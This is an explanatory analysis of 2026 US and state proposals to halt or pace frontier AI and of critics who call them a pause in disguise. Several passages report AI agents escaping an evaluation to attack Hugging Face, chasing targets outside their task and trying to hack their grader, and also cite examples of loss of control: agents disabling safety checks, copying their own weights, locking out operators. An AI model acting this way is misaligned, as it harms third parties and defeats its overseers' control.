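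The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions without permission, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the power as applying when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm", but the bill also covers much less serious incidents. A coding agent that switched off a safety check to finish a job faster would fit its literal wording. The safeguard against a full shutdown in that case is the requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

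The definition also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (staged attacks that look for a system's flaws) or "other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the incident that publicized the bill might not have triggered its main power. The Secretary could reply that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. A company would answer that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing".

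#### The order, the fines and the appeal

Before ordering a shutdown, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable. It must also notify users, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied, which officials then check by audit or inspection. Because the company keeps the weights, it could turn the system back on later. The Secretary must also report the order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

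A company that fails to meet its ordinary duties faces a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that defies an order faces up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold, fines for 25 days of defiance could equal that revenue.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and failure to reply counts as a refusal. Within 60 days of the order, the company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

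The bill does not mention training runs. All four abilities concern a system that people are using, so a company whose product was halted could keep building its successor. However, under the bill a proportionate order "may include" any of the listed actions, which does not clearly rule out others. A Secretary who wanted to stop a training run might rely on that phrase, but would have to persuade a court that a law about deployed products also covers training.

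### Kennedy's button and the FRONTIER Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. According to the Turkish outlet A News, it would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to fit it with a kill switch, and the developer would decide when to use it. This falls far short of a moratorium, because the government could not order a halt and a company with a working switch could keep training any model it wanted. The risk of a de facto ban depends on how "advanced" is defined and whether a seller must be able to shut off every copy. Senator Rand Paul, who objected to the bill, asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions.

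The FRONTIER Act gives the government more power than either of these, and also restricts that power more tightly. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its duties rise with a company's size:

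- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it releases the model, and must report serious safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department, which keeps a public registry.
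- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether it keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

Most of this is expensive paperwork. A separate part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this power clearly covers training. It also applies before any harm occurs.

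An order can begin as provisional, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time, and must lift it once the risk has passed. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

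Two of the bill's provisions are more relevant to the charge of a pause by stealth than its sponsors' assurances are. Officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, and would have to consider every two years whether to raise them, which addresses Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about fixed thresholds. The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

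In June the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models after learning of a way around one model's safeguards, and it lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act had been law, an order based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk would have needed a stated basis, an expiry date and a hearing. An order based on other grounds, such as ordinary export policy, could still have avoided these requirements. Even so, the bill would limit the government's power to halt AI in some ways while expanding it in others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is a disguised moratorium.

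### Registration in New York, and some smaller proposals

New York's RAISE Act, already enacted, requires developers to register from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, October 2026; Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). The registration requirement would be closer to a ban if the state could refuse or withdraw registration and forbid work without it.

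The FRONTIER Act would block that route. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the RAISE Act among the state laws that the bill aims to override, and the bill would bar states from requiring risk-related registration "as a condition of" developing or releasing a model. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the earlier draft might also have displaced three state laws on frontier developers. A federal registry may therefore replace New York's.

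In the UK, a proposed amendment would create a last-resort shutdown power. Two other American proposals would add costs but, as described, would not give anyone such a power. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes as asking the National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a 2023 bill, and Politico's unnamed sources said that drafts made companies legally responsible for reducing the harms of their models.

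### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Employees of frontier AI companies published the Pacing the Frontier letter on 28 July, five days after the two House bills. It asks the US government to help build the tools for a deliberate slowdown but leaves open whether to use them. More than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

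A letter binds nobody, so the de facto ban version of the accusation cannot apply to it directly. It could apply to a law that carried out the letter's request, depending on the tools Congress chose. Inspectors in data centres would not prevent anyone from training a model, but chips that needed a regular message from the authorities to keep working would make all training depend on the authorities' consent, even if they never withheld it.

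The two endorsements are hard to interpret. A company that would like to slow down but fears that its rivals would not has good reason to want verification, but a company hoping to impose monitoring costs on smaller competitors might sign the same letter. Either way, the endorsements commit the companies to much less than the House bills would.

### A bill that does ban and pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would impose the kind of pause that the other sponsors are accused of wanting. It would halt the development of "advanced" AI, generally meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence,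 which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* summarises as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or can act to destroy or disempower humanity.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. By contrast, a company under an AI Kill Switch order has to keep its model's weights.

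Sanders is open about wanting to slow AI down. "It doesn’t take a genius to say, ‘slow it down,’" he told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some current employees of AI companies also support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

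The important difference from the House bills is the default. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the halt begins by law and lasts until officials act to end it, while under the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, work continues unless officials act to stop a named company. The default matters more because ending the Sanders–Casar pause depends on staffing a government department. President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and an administration that thought so might well leave the department's posts empty. That would prolong the pause, which has no deadline.

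| Proposal | What it forbids on taking effect | Who can trigger a halt | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No development; the duty to be able to shut down follows by rule | Secretary of Homeland Security, after a covered incident | No end date; the Secretary lifts the order or a court overturns it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Selling an advanced model without a kill switch | The developer | The developer decides |
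| FRONTIER Act | No development; releasing a frontier model without a published report | Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Lapses after 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final, renewable), or earlier if the risk passes |
| RAISE Act registration | Failing to register | Nobody, through registration alone | No halt to end |
| Pacing the Frontier letter | Nothing | Nobody | No halt to end |
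| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; training or modifying advanced systems; deploying unreleased ones | Nobody needs to; the pause is automatic | The pause ends when the new department has its staff and rules; the superintelligence ban is permanent |

### A covered developer with no incident

Suppose a company earned $3 billion last year from a model that took $200 million of computing to train. Over three years it has brought in $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. It is now training a successor with 3 × 10^26 operations, and nothing has gone wrong. (All these figures are invented.)

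Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an AI company would have nothing to do until Homeland Security issues its rule. It would then have to show that it can stop its model, cut off users and suspend accounts, which a company selling access through its own servers can largely do already. If it also publishes the model's weights, it would need an exemption or a lenient interpretation of the Act. The company could keep training its next model throughout.

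The FRONTIER Act requires more. The company falls into the top tier, so it must publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register, and open its records to a licensed outside assessor. An assessor who decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Compliance could easily cost millions of dollars and delay a release. That cost is small compared with $12 billion of spending, and no step requires the company to stop training.

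Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the successor's training would stop the day the pause begins, because the run is thirty times over the threshold. The company could apparently keep selling the existing model but could not modify or fine-tune it. Going by The Standard's summary, that would rule out retraining the model to fix a safety flaw, unless the bill has an exception for repairs.

### The same developer under an emergency order

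Suppose an agent built on the company's model copies the model's weights to an outside server without permission. The AI Kill Switch Act lists this as an example of loss of control, and the exclusion for testing does not apply because the copying happens at a customer's office. On a Monday, the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a full shutdown.

The company turns the model off, tells its customers and preserves the weights. It has until Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If it uses the full 48 hours and hears nothing back, its request counts as refused by the following Monday, and the model stays off throughout. The company is losing about $8.2 million of revenue a day, less than half the maximum fine for defiance, so it has a financial reason to obey. It can go to court at once, but the case might take months, and in the meantime only the Secretary can lift the order. Training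 of the successor continues unless the Secretary relies on the phrase "may include".

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would first have to find that the escaped weights created an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. A provisional order could then stop both the product and the successor's training run. It could also cover models trained largely on the product's outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by starting a near-copy. If the company asked for a hearing on day 10, it would get an answer by day 40. If the Secretary issued a final order on day 45, it would run to day 135, and the Secretary would need to make a new finding to extend it.

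No court can review the provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds, so the company could be halted for 45 days without a judge looking at the merits. For this company the order is a pause in the ordinary sense, but it is not a moratorium on frontier AI, since its competitors are still training. To halt all of them, the Secretary would need a separate finding about each developer's models and would have to renew each finding every 90 days. A determined Secretary could attempt this, and a court reviewing the orders could set them aside only if they were arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a fairly deferential standard.

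### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The RAISE Act was the only one of these measures in law, with registration due to have begun in November and the act due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal bills had made little progress. The last recorded step for the AI Kill Switch Act was its introduction on 23 July. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed H.R. 9925 as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass his bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Paul did. Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

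Sanders introduced his bill as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. In November, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that the bill was still in committee. A vote had looked unlikely all autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy or Sanders proposals, or on a separate safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had said that AI legislation could not be rushed.

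Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress convenes that month, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House version's original backers, has called for a pause on advanced AI to top the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

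## How did industry and accelerationist critics frame the 2026 proposals?

The two House bills mostly leave training alone, so critics needed evidence from outside the text to accuse the sponsors of planning a pause, and few tried. Most called the bills dangerous, useless or badly drafted. After Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown, many of them turned their attention from the bills to the companies.

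### Schachtel's inference from the funders

Jordan Schachtel, who publishes a newsletter called The Dossier, made the clearest accusation of a pause by stealth. Writing in American Greatness, a conservative magazine, he inferred the aim of the AI Kill Switch Act from the five groups that endorsed it and the people who fund them. The strongest form of this argument is that legislators rely on advocacy groups for technical bills, the groups depend on donors, and some AI safety donors think frontier development ought to stop. Those donors cannot get a moratorium through Congress, so it would make sense for them to fund a push for the power to halt AI first. The sponsors' assurances would then count for little, since the sponsors might not know why the donors want the bill.

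The argument holds only if the money went where Schachtel thinks it did, the donors want a halt, and their wishes shaped the bill. Public records can be used to check only the first claim. American private foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, so readers can check whether a given foundation paid a given group. Groups that lobby usually don't have to name their donors publicly, so a gap in the filings wouldn't prove that they received no such money. Even a confirmed grant wouldn't show that the donor wanted a halt or influenced the bill. Foundations often fund groups that disagree with each other, and a 2024 grant for general policy work was not payment for a bill that nobody had drafted.

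The endorsements are weak evidence too, because groups worried about AI catastrophe would probably endorse an honest kill-switch bill as well. To use invented figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the bill is a disguised pause, and that such groups would endorse a disguised pause 90% of the time and an honest bill 70% of the time. The endorsements should then raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 12.5%. A memo in which an endorser describes the switch as a step towards a moratorium would be stronger evidence for Schachtel's claim, because an honest bill would be unlikely to produce one.

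Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the bill's endorsers, gave a reason that fits its text. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie called the bill a commonsense safeguard that would keep humans in control. The sponsors described it similarly in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, as requiring developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Someone with a hidden aim could have written both statements, so they do not refute Schachtel, but he has to supply evidence of one.

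Schachtel had earlier made a similar charge, with more evidence, against Humans First, a campaign that presses the Trump movement to regulate AI. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, effective altruists were involved in the group's origins. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to give money where it does the most good, and many of its members consider AI catastrophe one of the most important problems. Some Trump allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a front for large donors that poses as a grassroots campaign. Schachtel claimed that its founders had packaged it to sell a regulatory programme to conservatives.

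The accusation of disguise has some evidence behind it, namely who started the group. But the accusation is about disguised regulation, and requiring approval before release falls far short of a moratorium. It is also hard to believe that Bannon and 60 others signed without reasons of their own.

Critics of the accelerationists have turned Schachtel's method against them, pointing to their funding and friendships. The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* reports that some technology experts regard Marc Andreessen as the leader of the accelerationist movement in the Republican Party. Andreessen gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign, and Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on David Sacks's AI team at the White House, came from Andreessen's firm. Bannon called the White House technology office "basically captive" to what he calls the "Broligarchs". Such ties are a reason to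 look harder at both the case for the kill switch and the case against it, but if they settled what a policy is for, they would discredit both cases equally.

### Thierer on abuse, China and free speech

Adam Thierer's objections to the AI Kill Switch Act do not depend on claims about anyone's motives. He argued that officials would misuse the power and that companies would treat compliance as proof of safety. He also disputed the lesson the sponsors drew from the Hugging Face attack. He told Reason that, by most accounts, the system did what its operators had directed it to do and found security holes along the way. If that is right, the incident shows that companies need better test environments and more careful instructions, which a government switch would not provide.

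This point is fair for some cyber incidents but does not fit this one well, because OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei's own account centres on this behaviour, describing a swarm of agents that went after targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Thierer could still reply that a switch in Washington would have been slow, since OpenAI itself took days to notice.

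Thierer is more persuasive about abuse. Models are an information and communications technology, so a power to switch one off is also a power to silence a source of information. He called it "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raised First Amendment concerns. These concerns have precedent, since Congress abandoned a proposed internet kill switch in 2010 partly for fear of its effect on speech. The strongest version of his argument is that emergency powers outlast the people who ask for them. Even if today's sponsors act in good faith, a later official may want to shut down a model over its answers about an election rather than its behaviour on a network. The requirement of a "covered incident" gives some protection, though the loose definition of loss of control weakens it.

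Thierer's concern differs from the slippery-slope version of the stealth charge. He fears that an administration would use the switch selectively against a product it disliked, whereas people who make the slope argument fear a general halt. Selective abuse would be bad, but it would not be a pause, and it might even speed up AI development at the companies the government favoured.

On competition, Thierer said that "American law does not govern Chinese systems", so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. Having a switch costs very little for a company that sells access through its own servers, which weakens the argument. But an order to use the switch would cost a great deal, and so might the power to issue one, if foreign customers came to doubt that an American model would still be running next month. A Politico article reposted by Ted Lieu's office gives this fear some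 support. It reported that governments abroad had grown wary of Washington's apparent control over models their people use, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. Diplomats would find that harder if US law required a switch.

Other critics of the kill switch made similar objections. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, opens with an imagined rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. The writer thinks such scenarios make "good science fiction" but bad policy. The example does raise a real problem, since a system that could lock out its operators might also disable the switch the law had made them install. This objection is about whether the switch works, and it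 would apply equally if the bill's sponsors opposed a pause. Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They want the powers specified, which suggests they do not see the bill as a disguised pause.

### Paul on breadth

Senator Rand Paul blocked the AI Emergency Button Act on the Senate floor on 16 September. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called this Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation. Senator John Kennedy had argued that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, could in the worst case put a model beyond human control. Paul did not dispute this. He thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and warned that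 an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, A News reports.

His argument is stronger than his example about drug prescriptions suggests. Many products that nobody would call frontier AI run on a general-purpose model from one of a few companies. If a hospital's prescription checker relies on such a model, the hospital might not need its own switch, but it would lose the checker if the developer shut the model down. A broad mandate may therefore force small firms to build switches they don't need, and it exposes everyone who depends on a large model to the risk of a shutdown. Careful drafting can solve the first problem, and the House bills do so with thresholds for computing cost or revenue. The second remains even in a well-drafted bill, although the AI Kill Switch Act requires officials to consider gentler steps, such as moving customers to an earlier model.

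Paul's objection is the closest of the four versions of the stealth charge to the de facto ban, since a duty covering all software containing some AI would drive small developers out. He did not go that far, and he made no claim about what Kennedy wanted. His offer of a study committee to Kennedy also suggests that he did not suspect a plot to halt AI.

### The letter as a call to stop

Pacing the Frontier drew a different kind of criticism from the bills. Its signers had asked the government to help build tools for a slowdown that they did not yet want to order, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said it "is not a call to stop". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, still read it as one. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) summarizes his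 complaint as the signers asking the government to stop their own work, and counts it as the most common theme among the negative responses.

In its strongest form, the complaint is that the signers are insincere. They include the chief executive and chief scientists of the companies doing the work, and if they believe that work may be catastrophic, they don't need permission to stop. If they carry on, the argument goes, either they don't believe it or they value their position more. Sinofsky's suspicion is almost the opposite of the charge that the proposals are a pause in disguise, because he doubts that the signers want a slowdown at all.

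The signers answered in the letter itself that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Vie McCoy, whose post The AI Daily Brief singled out as closest to the signers' reasoning, pointed out that they were asking the government to do something the labs cannot do themselves. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, rejected the comparison with the 2023 campaign and said that this was not "Pause AI 2.0". He compared the letter to a forecast of a 50% chance of a storm, which sensible people prepare for without cancelling their afternoon plans. Peter Wildeford reported that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause, which supports Ball's reading.

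In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that he had signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly out of fear, since it would be disturbing if so many insiders really thought matters were this serious. "Well, we do and it is disturbing," he added. His account is some evidence of sincerity, because he knows some of the signers, but he can vouch only for those he knows among more than 1,100. His guess about the critics' fear is no better founded than their guesses about his motives.

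Statements by some supporters supported the critics' reading. David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, described the letter as a thousand employees begging the government to slow things down. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that if he had a magic button to slow AI capabilities worldwide, he would press it that day. A critic who saw only those two posts would reasonably conclude that the letter called for an immediate slowdown. Roon's wish can't be attributed to every signer, but at least one signer held that view.

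#### A global gatekeeper

Thierer criticized the letter more harshly than the kill-switch bill. He called it outrageous that the two leading American labs had asked the government to push for global limits on the whole sector, and found the prospect of a "global AI gatekeeper" very troubling. The AI Daily Brief paraphrases him as saying that a mandatory "national surrender" to a worldwide pacing body would leave China unconstrained and America more exposed.

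The newsletter's own writer also complained that much of US AI policy depends on a handful of officials and the president's mood on a given day, and that "once power is handed to the government, it does not come back". To the writer, the signers seemed to be imagining a more conscientious government than the one they had.

Together these objections make the best case that the letter leads somewhere its signers would dislike. A body able to hold every developer in the world to an agreed pace needs permanent monitoring and the power to punish violators, and whoever controls it will be tempted to use it for other things. This is a slippery-slope version of the charge, in which the letter leads to a global authority instead of a moratorium. It isn't evidence that the signers are dishonest. Its weakest step is the one from verification tools to a global authority, because governments can pay for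 research on verification, and even agree on inspections, without giving any one body the power to command. Thierer's two complaints are also in tension. If the gatekeeper couldn't constrain China, it would hardly be a world authority, though it could still hinder Americans.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers partly conceded the point, writing that nobody would slow down unilaterally. O'Callahan treats it as a problem to work on. He says that the Chinese Communist Party, which he generally despises, talks well about AI safety and has the same interest in staying in control as everyone else. He adds that both sides would need verification, and argues that outsiders would notice if the leading Chinese companies stopped because they publish their models' weights.

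That last argument only covers the models a company publishes. A company could keep releasing good models while training a better one in private. Amodei, who signed the same letter, had just made this point in a post about open-weight models, warning that the truly dangerous models might be trained in secret.

#### Zuckerberg and "doom"

Mark Zuckerberg attacked the rival labs on 28 July, the day the letter came out and more than six weeks before Amodei's essay. He said their discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter the same day.

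Zuckerberg argues that anyone who restricts powerful AI has to choose the few who may have it, and that wide distribution is both safer and more American. Critics of Amodei's post on open weights made the same argument more bluntly. They had a good example in the open Chinese model that had helped Hugging Face fend off OpenAI's agents. Meta and other companies had signed an open letter in favour of open weights a few days earlier, and Meta's business had long benefited from openness, so Zuckerberg's principles matched his interests. These arguments don't accuse anyone of hiding a plan, and someone could make them while believing that the doomsayers are sincere and that their sincerity is the problem.

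### Amodei asks for a slowdown

The argument changed in September, when a leading executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. His second was that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, if more capable and just as badly behaved, might within six to twelve months be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

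His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices, including during training. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some forms of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
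3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said it means that companies take long enough to align and safeguard a model, and that outsiders confirm this. He also said that pausing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous ones by studying them. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* accepted the distinction and said that Amodei was not calling for a moratorium.

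How far pacing differs from a pause depends on the limit. If the companies agreed not to train a model more than, say, twice as capable as the last one until evaluators had cleared that one, a cautious evaluator could hold up the whole field for months. An observer might call that a pause, but it would have a condition for ending, and companies could keep working on everything else. Critics could fairly press Amodei on what happens when the evaluators aren't satisfied. They could no longer accuse him of hiding a wish to slow AI down, since he had stated it in bold type.

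### Sacks tells them to go ahead

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was previously the White House's AI and crypto czar, responded on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026) printed at length. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the frontier and that, by their own account, their lead was widening. If their unreleased models frightened them, he argued, they should slow down, and he would support the decision. But they should not pretend to need anyone's permission, or a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

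He suspected them of wanting an approval process that would override ordinary product liability, under which a company pays for the damage its products do. He also suspected that they wanted evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to police competitors who were nowhere near the frontier. He said METR was too entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent. He argued that the slowdown itself was good business. After the Hugging Face attack, he said, customers wanted predictable models and the companies faced huge liability if a product enabled a serious cyberattack, so it made sense to trade some power for reliability.

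This is a strong statement of the capture version of the accusation. Sacks can explain everything the companies did without supposing that they feared catastrophe or wanted a halt. He also distinguished pacing from a ban more carefully than many critics did. He thought a voluntary slowdown would create room for a better conversation than Bernie Sanders's "shut it all down", which was how Sacks described the Sanders–Casar plan announced ten days earlier.

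He also proposed a test. If the companies slowed down on their own, they would earn goodwill. If they did not, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

A sincere firm would fail Sacks's test just as a cynical one would. The reason can be shown with a standard prisoner's dilemma between two leading firms, using invented payoffs. Each firm gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

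In partial reply, Sacks said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it". Two firms can reach and monitor an agreement far more easily than ten, and if their lead is widening, they need not wait for the others. But it is less clear than he implies that they could do this lawfully, because agreements between competitors to limit output can violate antitrust law. Sacks thinks it is a pretence to say that the law has to change first, while Amodei thinks that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging. Neither position makes much sense as a cover for a secret moratorium. An executive who wanted one would be unlikely to begin by asking for legal clarity, and Sacks was urging the companies to go further on their own than they had offered to.

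Anthropic did take the first step alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would match it, and Amodei (2026) reported in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that embedded evaluators had started work. That counts against the claim that the companies would do nothing without a favourable law, though letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession than slowing down.

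#### Capture as a reason for more regulation

Townhall, a conservative site, went a little further than Sacks and said the push looked like a textbook case of regulatory capture. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, criticized Amodei from the opposite direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom and that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable, but objected that Amodei was proposing to write the rules of a race his own company was winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, and concluded that the public should take him just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

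Sacks and Karpf start from nearly the same suspicion of capture, but Sacks concludes that Washington should leave frontier AI to the market, while Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself. The capture charge alone is therefore not an argument against preparing to halt AI, and it may be an argument for preparing with public officials in charge.

### Trump and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". He also said that "very negative forces" were behind the growing opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. WLRN quotes him asking on Truth Social when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

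Trump's question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's reply of the day before, because strong regulation that would bankrupt Anthropic and OpenAI isn't a scheme to enrich them. Sacks might say that the companies want a weak version and that Trump was describing a strong one. Trump's main objection, that a leader who slows down loses the lead and that an American halt would help China, doesn't depend on anyone's motives. This is a serious argument against a unilateral slowdown. It has less force against building the means to verify a joint one, which the July signers had requested and which nobody can use alone.

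China's government objected to the essay, calling the talk of a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said such talk would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a passage in which the Global Times, a state newspaper, described an attempt to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

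Beijing's charge is regulatory capture between countries, in which the leading country writes rules for everyone and uses them to stay ahead. Much of Amodei's essay supports this charge. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and that coordinated pacing could gain time without sacrificing the US lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other measures he wanted alongside pacing, including limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stronger protection against model theft. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a shared limit on the pace of AI development from a country that is also trying to restrict its access to chips. Amodei does want to keep China behind, but he isn't concealing it, since he set out these conditions in public.

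Trump feared that a slowdown by American firms would let China catch up, while Beijing feared that an international regime on American terms would keep China behind. Both could be right, since they had different measures in mind. John Strand, who owns a security company and had been inclined to think the executives' calls purely performative, told TechRadar that their sincerity hardly mattered while the two governments had such strong reasons not to slow down.

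### Readings of the second essay

In November Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same essay proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a requirement to pace the frontier. An opponent could fairly point out that the July letter asked only for tools, the September essay asked companies to coordinate, and the November essay asked for a statute. This is the most useful sequence that any supporter of preparedness provided in 2026 for the slippery-slope version of the charge. It shows one man asking for more as the year went on while, by his account, the danger was growing quickly. It doesn't show that having the tools caused the later demands, because nobody had built the tools yet.

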